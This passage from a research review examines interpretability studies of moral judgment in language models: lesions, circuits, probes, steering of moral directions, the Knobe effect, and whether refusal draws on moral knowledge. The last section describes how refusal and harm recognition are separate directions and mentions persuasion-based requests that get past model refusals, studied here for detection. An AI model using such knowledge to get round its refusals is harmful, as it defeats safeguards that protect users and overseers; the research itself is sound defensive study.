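None of these averages isolates moral judgment. Of the 72 combinations of a social lesion with another social task, only two pair the norm tasks with each other, and 28 pair a norm task with one of the other seven. Very different results could produce the same average loss of 7.9 points. Every combination might lose 7.9 points, in which case moral judgment would be no more separate from reading emotions than reading emotions is from reading beliefs. Or lesions might lower scores only within each group, by 30 points between the two norm tasks and by about 12 points among the other seven.

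The limits for tasks outside the social area are also loose. If the norm lesions caused all the damage that social lesions did outside that area, those tasks would lose 9.0 points on average. The norm tasks could lose as much as 16.7 points from lesions chosen outside the social area. The published results therefore do not show whether moral judgment separates from mathematics and language in both directions, or whether it separates from the reading of emotions and beliefs. A diagram in the paper shows which tasks share neurons but does not include the numbers.

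Han and colleagues tested every lesion on every other task, so the missing figures should exist. Those for the lesion chosen using the moral judgment task would be especially informative, because different explanations of what the lesioned neurons do predict damage to different tasks.

| What the neurons mainly track | Other tasks that should suffer |
|---|---|
| Whether an act breaks a norm | Appropriateness |
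| Whether an event is pleasant or unpleasant | Appropriateness, the three emotion tasks, interactions |
| What people think and want | Beliefs, goals, the three emotion tasks |
| The format with two solved examples | Appropriateness, emotions with solved examples, seven of the physical tasks |

Pleasantness is the most worrying of these alternatives because it varies with the right answer in so many of the social tasks. Beliefs and roles are useful controls because, for example, seeing a candle outside a bakery is no less pleasant than seeing it inside. If only performance on appropriateness were damaged, that would be the best evidence that some neurons serve moral judgment in particular, but two tasks with the same format and similar content would still be a narrow basis for that conclusion.

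### How separate the neurons are

Han and colleagues also compared the lists of chosen neurons directly. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same area and 3.0% for two tasks in different areas. Tasks within the social area had an average overlap of 8.6%, the lowest of the four areas.

In a model with two million neurons, each list would contain 2,000. Two social tasks, with 8.6% overlap, would share about 317 of these neurons, so more than four fifths of the neurons on each list would not appear on the other. Tasks from different areas, with 3.0% overlap, would share about 117, far more than the few that two random lists would share.

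The moral judgment task almost certainly has a list of neurons unlike the arithmetic lists, but so would nearly any task, so this difference is weak evidence that moral judgment is a distinct ability inside the model. Some of the difference is also error, since attribution patching gives only estimates. Two norm tasks are too few to show that moral judgment is a distinct ability. Researchers would need several varied moral tasks whose lists resembled one another more than they resembled the lists for emotions or beliefs.

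The contrast between areas also shrinks as the lists get longer. With the top 5% of neurons, tasks in the same area overlapped by 14.1% and tasks in different areas by 10.2%. Han and colleagues infer that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons, and note that longer lists overlap more by chance. But random lists of this size would overlap by only about 2.6%, so the four areas appear to share many of the less important neurons. A model could have a few specialised neurons within a largely shared system, which is the arrangement Chater warned about. "Modular" is a fair description of these results if it means that the parts are partly independent, rather than that each area has its own system.

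#### Shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same area might share neurons only because their texts use similar words. Social tasks, for example, mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. To check, Han and colleagues had a program sort the 46 tasks into four groups, first by the overlap of their neurons and then by the similarity of their texts. They scored each sorting by its agreement with the real areas, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Sorting by neurons scored 0.78. Sorting by text scored 0.12 when similarity was measured by shared words and 0.39 when it was measured by SBERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences.

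Belonging to the same area also predicted overlap after the researchers controlled for how similar the texts were. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they measured similarity with SBERT and 0.38 to 0.47 with three cruder measures, so similar meanings may account for a good part of the overlap but not all of it.

These controls compare whole texts, but attribution patching selects neurons by the difference between two paired texts. "Ali won the competition" and a story about refusing to lie have little in common, but each is more pleasant than the text it is paired with, so neurons sensitive to pleasantness could appear on both lists. A control for this would compare the differences within the pairs.

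#### The comparison with GPT-2

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. GPT-2 represents the meanings of words about people and objects, so if those meanings were enough to produce the four groups, its neurons should form them too. Tasks from the same area overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different areas, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six large models. Most of the difference in GPT-2 came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to about 1.6, and the difference was barely significant.

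This is good evidence that the test materials alone do not produce the pattern, but weaker evidence about what the neurons in the larger models are doing. GPT-2 got both texts right in only 9% of social pairs, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer for both. Attribution patching is meant to find neurons that help a model tell the two texts apart, and GPT-2 may have had few of them. A larger model that does tell them apart could still be relying on pleasantness.

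### Form and use in language

Separating two groups of tasks does not make either group a unit. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, drew attention to this problem with ten tasks in five models of two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". The other five concern its use, such as naming the capital of France or remembering which box holds an apple. (They call the first group "formal", which is not the formal reasoning of the 46-task study.)

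A lesion can reveal that some neurons are necessary for a task, but not whether they are enough for it. Hanna and colleagues looked instead for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task while every other connection carries activations from a text with a different answer. They measured how well a circuit works by its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

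Here *m* is the intact model's preference for the right answer, *m*<sub>∅</sub> is its preference when all its connections carry the misleading activations, and *m*<sub>C</sub> is its preference when only the circuit is intact. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, the faithfulness is 6.8 ÷ 8, or 0.85, the level the researchers required. The circuits typically contained 1% to 3% of a model's connections.

The circuits for different tasks overlapped little. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. By this measure there was no single language system, because the form tasks were nearly as separate from one another as from the use tasks.

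A second test gave a different result. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form tasks recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on other form tasks, while circuits run on a task from the other group recovered only about 1% to 5%. A program that grouped the tasks by these results put all five form tasks together. Circuits for related tasks can therefore do a small part of each other's work, even when they consist mostly of different connections.

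Han and colleagues found a more unified language area: overlap within it was ten times as high as overlap with other areas. Their models were larger, and they compared neurons in the feed-forward blocks instead of connections throughout the network. Their three nearly identical noun tasks probably also raised the figure. In Hanna and colleagues' study, every feed-forward block appeared in every circuit, but each block contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks can use different parts of the same block.

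Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because language models are generally poor at it and circuits are easiest to find for tasks that a model does well. The much larger models in the 46-task study did well enough on the norm tasks to make a circuit search worthwhile, if researchers can run one on models of that size. They could find a circuit for moral judgment, disable everything else, and see whether what remained could judge appropriateness, read emotions or add numbers. If it could judge appropriateness but not read emotions, that would be evidence that moral tasks share a mechanism, and a lesion study alone could not provide such evidence.

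### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Aphasia comes in several types. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Several groups have damaged language models and compared the resulting deficits with those of patients. This work concerns language, not values, but it tests how closely a selective deficit in a model resembles one in a person.

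Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 texts from lesioned models with about a billion parameters each. Symptoms appeared about equally often after damage to attention blocks (57% of texts) and feed-forward blocks (59%), but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic writing, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the form of words. Problems with grammar and meaning came mainly from damage to the early layers.

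The lesioned models differed greatly from people with aphasia, whose speech the researchers scored in the same way:

| Symptom | People with aphasia | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repeating in loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also clustered differently. In a subset that speech therapists checked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some of the looping occurred because the models always chose the most probable word. Still, the comparison is a reason not to give a damaged model a patient's diagnosis on the basis of one matching symptom. A model that fails moral cases after a lesion may have nothing else in common with the patients who were injured as infants.

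In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) report a closer match. They trained a program to predict the location of a stroke patient's brain damage from the proportions of different errors the patient made. They then gave it the error proportions of a damaged model that names pictures and completes sentences, and compared the predicted damage with the actual damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The two matched better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions. This result could not show that brains and models share a mechanism, and Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that they do. The program receives only error proportions, so a random generator with the same proportions would produce the same prediction.

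Matching individual items is harder. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked whether a damaged model misnames the same pictures as patients with aphasia. They added random noise to the weights of a picture-naming model and compared its answers to 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. The model works with pieces of written words and has no stage for assembling sounds, so they predicted that it would match patients on errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not on errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

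The results mostly agreed. The correlation across pictures was between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of the eight kinds of response, but only 0.11 for real words that sound like the target and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it. But Yang and colleagues had made no firm forecast for two of the six that matched. One of those was invented words that sound like the target, which also seem to involve sound.

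Their design would work well for studying moral judgment. Researchers could predict that lesioning the neurons for moral judgment will mainly affect the model's verdicts on the self-serving acts that patients with early ventromedial damage tend to accept. They could then check whether the model misjudges the same cases as the patients. A drop in the overall score would be much weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage could cause it.

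Researchers can also find a selective deficit by searching for one. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the speech of people with aphasia and used it to help choose which attention heads to disable.

 

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that this method succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. In one model, for example, disabling 101 heads turned a fluent retelling of Cinderella into fragments that resembled Broca's aphasia.

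However, the two types of lesion were not very distinct. A Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion of the same model typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set, about three times as many as expected by chance. The types also did not carry over to other prompts, where only 1 of the lesioned models' 184 answers showed the targeted type of aphasia. The models still had trouble with language, and their median score on short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. A search for lesions that make a model approve of cruelty could go wrong in the same way, by finding a lesion that changes the verdict on one story but only impairs the model on others.

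The same team also added a direction to the activity of undamaged models, using the average difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. This worked much better than lesions on new prompts. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions of the same models. The directions for the two types were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 would mean identical. A small remainder distinguished the two types, and adding only the Wernicke remainder produced Wernicke-like speech in all 11 models.

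## What happens when moral representations are altered

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose neurons by their effect on a model's answers. They can also look for a direction in the model's activity that tracks moral content, then strengthen, weaken or remove it. If removing it impaired moral judgment but spared mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, that would be a single dissociation. To show this, researchers would have to measure both kinds of ability after the change, and few have done so.

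### What probes find

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. If *h* is the activity on some text, the probe decides that the text has the property when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the threshold *b*. The weights are a direction, because a text scores higher when the model's activity while reading it contains more of the pattern given by the weights.

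Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, mainly on the small open model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe covers one foundation from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on innate concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences about its foundation from neutral sentences of similar length and topic.

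All six probes did this almost perfectly, so comparing their directions is more informative. The average cosine between the directions was about 0.26. It would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the six concerns with nothing in common. Six probes for other properties, such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013 when Reblitz-Richardson built them in the same way. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but each is mostly distinct.

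Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, so what they have in common may not be morality. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate emotion from morality. Pleasantness was a similar confound in the two norm tasks in Han and colleagues' lesion study.

The probes also only have to separate sentences about moral matters from other sentences, which a model could do without knowing which acts are wrong. Vocabulary alone may even be enough, since every probe was right on at least 94% of the test sentences at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that accuracy levels off within the first few thousand training steps, so it can't be used to track what a model learns in the rest of pretraining.

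The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson found new directions in a larger model, using short moral stories written by psychologists. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. These were lower than the average cosine of 0.41 between directions for different foundations found from the original sentences by the same method. Part of the mismatch is probably noise, since there were only five stories per foundation. Still, it is risky to treat any one of these directions as the model's concept of care or loyalty.

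Another set of probes picked out dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as whether a nurse should break protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remainder represents the conflict itself, but acknowledges that some of it probably reflects writing style, because the dilemmas read more like stories than the single-foundation sentences did.

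Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for each moral foundation, they took a model's average activity on stories about that foundation and subtracted its average activity on stories about breaches of convention. This comparison is stricter than one with neutral sentences, because both sets of stories describe someone breaking a norm. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

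In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than comparison posts did. Some of these differences may be small, since Yu and colleagues report only that a post about the foundation would outrank a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% by chance. Still, finding the directions in base models supports the view that models learn about moral concerns in pretraining.

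### Readable but unused

A probe can detect a property in a model's activity even if the later layers don't use it. In the invented example of attribution patching, neuron B responded strongly to whether Mia kept or returned the wallet but had almost no effect on the verdict. Activity along a whole direction can also track a property while having almost no effect on the model's output.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report a possible case in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They took 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each. They gave these to the base and post-trained models of Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter Google model, and measured how much each model preferred "Yes" to "No" as its verdict. They mainly compared the results for the sympathetic and condemning versions.

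| Measure | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Rise in preference for "Yes" with sympathetic framing | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and verdict directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The rise is measured in logits. The verdict direction is the pattern of activity that raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". In the base model, the framing direction was almost at right angles to the verdict direction, so changing the framing hardly moved the activity towards either answer. In the post-trained model, the two directions partly lined up.

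Konrad and colleagues then tested whether the post-trained model uses the framing. When they replaced the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages, the effect of framing fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Replacing ten randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce it. They conclude that post-training connected the verdict to a representation of framing that already existed before post-training.

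This conclusion is well supported for the post-trained model but less certain for the base model, which continues a text and may not treat a question as something to answer. If the base model can't give sensible yes-or-no verdicts in this format on even the clearest cases, the lack of a framing effect would be only weak evidence about framing in particular. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt would make the test fairer.

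The framing is also part of how someone tells a story, and a good judge might try to disregard it. The study is therefore more about how moral information reaches an answer than about whether the model knows right from wrong. Konrad and colleagues also did not test general capability after disabling the ten heads, so they did not show a dissociation from it.

A probe may still read moral content after a lesion even if the model can no longer use it, so lesion studies have to test the model's answers too. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) does this by checking how its moral vectors affect both probes and generated text. Reblitz-Richardson also removed directions for single foundations and found that this mainly changed how the model continued texts about the same foundation. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare these with random directions and treats the result as preliminary.

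### Steering moral answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether models use their directions by steering, which means adding some of a direction to the activity as the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *v* is the direction and α sets how much of it to add, or subtract if α is negative. Activity is much larger in some models than in others, so they expressed α as a fraction ρ of the activity's typical size and kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2.

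They measured the effect with a questionnaire psychologists use to find out how much people care about each foundation. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell almost in a straight line with ρ. The slope was 1.42 for the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.41 for its base version, so the strongest push moved the post-trained model's answers by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Post-training raised the slope even more in Mistral-7B, from 0.13 to 2.62, but made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. Post-training therefore doesn't always strengthen the connection between moral representations and answers, although the Gemma result might suggest that it does.

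Yu and colleagues also measured general capability after steering, using 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Within the normal range of ρ, none of the 11 models lost more than 2.25 percentage points. The result for one model is weak evidence, because it scored only 26.45% before steering and guessing among four options gives 25%. When the steering was twice as strong, the largest loss was 5.2 points.

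A more finely targeted method sometimes reduced general capability more. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, programs that split a model's activity into many narrower features, and steered with the ten features closest to each moral direction. This usually changed the questionnaire answers more than steering with the whole direction did. But the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 3.45 points on MMLU, compared with at most 0.6 with whole-direction steering.

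These experiments changed models' moral answers while lowering MMLU scores only slightly, but they aren't evidence that a model can lose knowledge of values and keep its general capability, because the questionnaire has no right answers. A model that puts more weight on loyalty after steering has changed what it endorses, and may still know that betraying a friend for money is wrong. To show a loss of knowledge, researchers would have to find errors on clear moral cases. They would also need to steer the model by the same amount in random directions, since steering this weak might leave MMLU scores unchanged whatever its direction.

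In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci steer models towards a chosen ethical framework and explicitly aim to preserve general competence. The same limit applies to their work, because a model that starts to reason more like a utilitarian, for example, has changed its approach to ethics but has not necessarily forgotten anything.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

"Good" can mean morally right, well written or worth a lot of money. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish these meanings. They chose 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medication, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, giving 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. In another 68 sentences, the same actions took place near an object that varied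 in price. For instance, the nurse at the kidney donation might wear a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

People and models rated the first set for morality and for grammar on a scale from −10 to +10. People's two ratings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. The correlation was significantly higher for three of the seven models, at 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. The other four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.07, did not differ significantly from people.

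The next table compares six of the models' ratings with human ratings and real prices. A model that distinguished between the kinds of value would have high correlations in the first and third columns of figures and near-zero correlations in the other two.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
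|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages, despite a grammatical mistake ("my retirement saving"). The reverse confusion did not appear in the six models' moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 or above and hardly at all with grammar or price.

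The results for price need more caution. Qwen's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with real prices when it rated the objects on their own, but only 0.24 when the objects appeared in the moral sentences. Part of this drop may be because the sentences were distracting. Cho and colleagues also had no human ratings for this task, only retail prices, so people might make some of the same mistake. Grammar is the only case where they showed that moral content influences models more than it influences people.

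The same mixture appeared inside the three open models. The direction for each kind of value was the average difference in activity across 48 pairs of contrasting texts. At one layer of Qwen, sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. The base versions of the models mixed the kinds of value too, so post-training can't be the only cause.

#### Removing the moral direction

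Cho and colleagues next changed the moral direction to test whether it caused the confusion. They removed it in some runs and reversed it in others by subtracting twice as much. They preferred reversal because its effects were more consistent. But reversal feeds the model false information, much as swapping in values from a twin text does, so it can exaggerate how much a model's moral judgment depends on the direction.

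On a separate set of 464 moral scenarios, the intervention lowered the correlation between Qwen's ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. In the same layers, Qwen's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The results were similar for Gemma and Mistral.

In the intact models, moral information was therefore interfering with judgments about other kinds of value, and an intervention could partly separate them. A correlation of 0.68 is still substantial, so much of the moral judgment survived and must have depended on something other than the altered direction at that layer.

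This may also explain why removing and reversing the direction both improved the grammar ratings. Reversing it might have cancelled some of the interference from elsewhere. If all the interference had come from this direction, reversing it should have made wrong acts seem more grammatical than right ones, which would not have improved the ratings.

The direction may also track something broader than morality. One contrasting pair consists of someone who smuggles clean water into a war zone and someone who detonates a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. These acts differ in how pleasant they are to read about as well as how right they are. If the direction mostly tracks pleasantness, the models were rating sentences as less grammatical because they were unpleasant, and removing the direction would still have damaged the models' moral ratings.

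#### A possible double dissociation

Altering the grammar direction had the opposite effect. The models' grammar ratings moved further from people's, and in some layers their moral ratings moved closer. Together with the previous result, this looks like a double dissociation between judging morality and judging grammar.

One lesion lowered the moral score and raised the grammar score, and the other did the reverse, with the undamaged model in between. A single variable, the weight the model gives to a sentence's content rather than its form, could explain this pattern. Requiring a reversed association guards against this kind of explanation, and a lesion that impaired or improved both judgments would help to rule it out.

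Judging grammar is part of language ability, so the first result is a narrow single dissociation between values knowledge and one piece of general capability. The only unrelated ability Cho and colleagues checked was rating the sizes of 32 animals. They counted a change in the other ratings as significant only if it was larger than the change in the animal-size ratings. They did not test mathematics, coding or factual knowledge, and the altered models might have become worse at all three. The study therefore does not establish a dissociation from general capability as a whole. Running a test such as MMLU on the same altered models would be a simple next step.

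The improvements in grammar and price ratings are evidence that the model's moral knowledge is connected to its other abilities. If they were separate, removing part of the moral knowledge would not have improved those ratings. Researchers who look only for losses after a lesion could miss such connections.

### The Knobe effect

Moral judgment also affects judgments about intention, in people as well as in models. Suppose Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. People tend to say he killed them intentionally. If he instead knew that the gadget would help babies and cared just as little, people are less likely to say he helped them intentionally. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe.

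*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested the base and post-trained versions of three models on 80 such scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. Each model rated each scenario 283 times, scoring how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10. The size of the effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

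| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios and showed an effect of 3.15. The larger Gemma-2-27B showed an effect of 0.39 in its base version and 6.07 after post-training, which is well above the human figure.

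For the last column, Raimondi and colleagues ran the base and post-trained versions of a model on the same scenario. At one layer, they replaced the post-trained model's activity with the base model's, then let the remaining post-trained layers run. They repeated this for every layer, and the table gives the smallest effect. The two versions' activity also differed most in the middle and later layers, so they conclude that the bias is located there.

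The patching is weaker evidence for a location than it seems. A layer's activity carries the results of all the layers before it, so replacing it with the base model's activity also undoes the effects of post-training in those earlier layers. The patched model effectively has base layers at the bottom and post-trained layers on top. An effect of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that gave every scenario the same rating would produce it too.

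Unlike Cho and colleagues, this team did measure general capability after the intervention. They used MMLU and three other tests, and the average score fell by 1.1 points for Llama, 0.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues describe the patching as "surgical", but these averages hide much larger changes. Two of the tests are enough to show this:

| Model | Test | Base | Post-trained | Patched |
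|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 45.4% | 60.2% | 55.4% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. After patching, Mistral lost almost ten points on it and gained about six on MMLU, so the two changes largely cancelled out in its average. On MMLU, all three patched models ended up within a point of their base versions. One would expect this if patching had undone much of the post-training in general and removed the Knobe effect as part of that.

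The experiment also did not test knowledge of values. Raimondi and colleagues measured how intentional the models rated Bill's act, but not whether the patched models still rated it as wrong. Evidence from people suggests that the Knobe effect can disappear while knowledge of right and wrong remains. Raimondi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Starita and others, which reports that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex abolishes the effect. Adults with such damage, including EVR, can often still explain what a person ought to do, so a model that has lost the effect may also have kept its knowledge of right and wrong.

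## Whether refusal draws on moral judgment

When a chatbot refuses a request, it usually gives a moral reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical, while 23% of the refusals included no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics 92% of the time. Readers may naturally infer that a model refuses because it has judged the request to be wrong, and that a model which stops refusing has lost its values.

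The reason a model gives for refusing may not be what caused the refusal. Post-training could have taught it to refuse whenever a request shows signs of danger, and to word the refusal in moral terms. Such a model could stop refusing and still be able to tell right from wrong, much as adult patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage kept their moral knowledge while their conduct deteriorated.

### Recognising harm and refusing

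A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply with it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's activity at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's words, activity for accepted harmful requests resembled activity for refused harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after some fixed tokens that follow every request, activity for accepted harmful requests resembled activity for accepted harmless ones. Activity therefore mainly tracked harmfulness at the first point and whether the model would refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

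Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They told a model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. Asking about a bomb is a better test. The model normally answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", meaning that a bomb could not cause harm. The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal regardless of what they mean in context. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the effect may be shallower than a real decision to decline.

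They also used the harmfulness signal to detect requests that rely on persuasion to get past a model's refusals. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of these requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests. Much of the information about harm was therefore present even where refusal was unreliable. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families and proposes a way to link the two directions.

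Recognising harm is only part of moral judgment. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, for example, but a request for help with it contains nothing dangerous. So even if refusal depends on recognising harm, it may not draw on what a model knows about fairness, loyalty or honesty.

### Moral content and refusal in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for this wider connection by separately measuring moral comprehension, moral judgment and refusal in four open models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). A model counted as comprehending moral content if a probe could tell moral texts from neutral ones. As with Reblitz-Richardson's earlier probes, this falls short of showing knowledge of values. Moral judgment was the model's approval or disapproval of what people did in short scenarios.

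The main experiment used OLMo-3 and pairs of matched requests. In one pair, a user asks for help with embezzling an employer's funds or with handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson transferred activity from one request to the other and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards refusal. A similar measurement covered approval and disapproval. The next step was to transfer only the part of the activity that lay along *k* moral directions, which came from the differences between moral and neutral texts. The share of the full effect that these directions reproduce is

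$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change after transferring } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change after transferring everything}}$$

If a decision depended only on the chosen moral directions, *R* would be about 1.

| Moral directions transferred | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgment kept changing as more moral directions were transferred, but refusal levelled off after three. Random directions had almost no effect on either. A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, slightly more than all sixteen moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a signal of harm and draws little on the broader moral content that judgment depends on.

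The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, about two thirds comes from something else in the requests. Some of that could come from their wording. For example, the request about embezzlement includes the phrase "without getting caught", which might encourage refusal by itself.

The gap between judgment and refusal is also uncertain, because refusal was measured on only 42 pairs of requests. At sixteen directions, the 95% interval for refusal ran from 0.13 to 0.41. That excludes the judgment figure of 0.66, but the judgment figure has some error too, and the study gives no interval for the gap itself. In a similar comparison with three moral directions, the gap was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the matter.

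The size of the gap also depends on the layer. At an earlier layer of OLMo-3, it was much smaller, with effects of 0.53 on judgment and 0.43 on refusal. OLMo-3 also seldom refuses requests of this kind. It refused only about 17% of the worst ones in a set graded by the user's intentions, so the experiment is better evidence about changes in the model's internal state than about actual refusals.

### The other three models

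The result was different in Llama-3.1, where moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to use much of the same moral content as judgment. The Llama result also answers a possible objection to the OLMo result, that moral directions taken from stories and statements could never have much effect on refusals, which are responses to requests.

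Qwen fell in between. Its moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal used less moral content than judgment did.

The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. While the model was reasoning about a request, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. Its refusals also depended on that reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. Seven cases are very few, but they suggest that a model that reasons before answering could bring moral considerations into a refusal even if it first reacts mostly to harm.

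### Moral judgment after the loss of refusal

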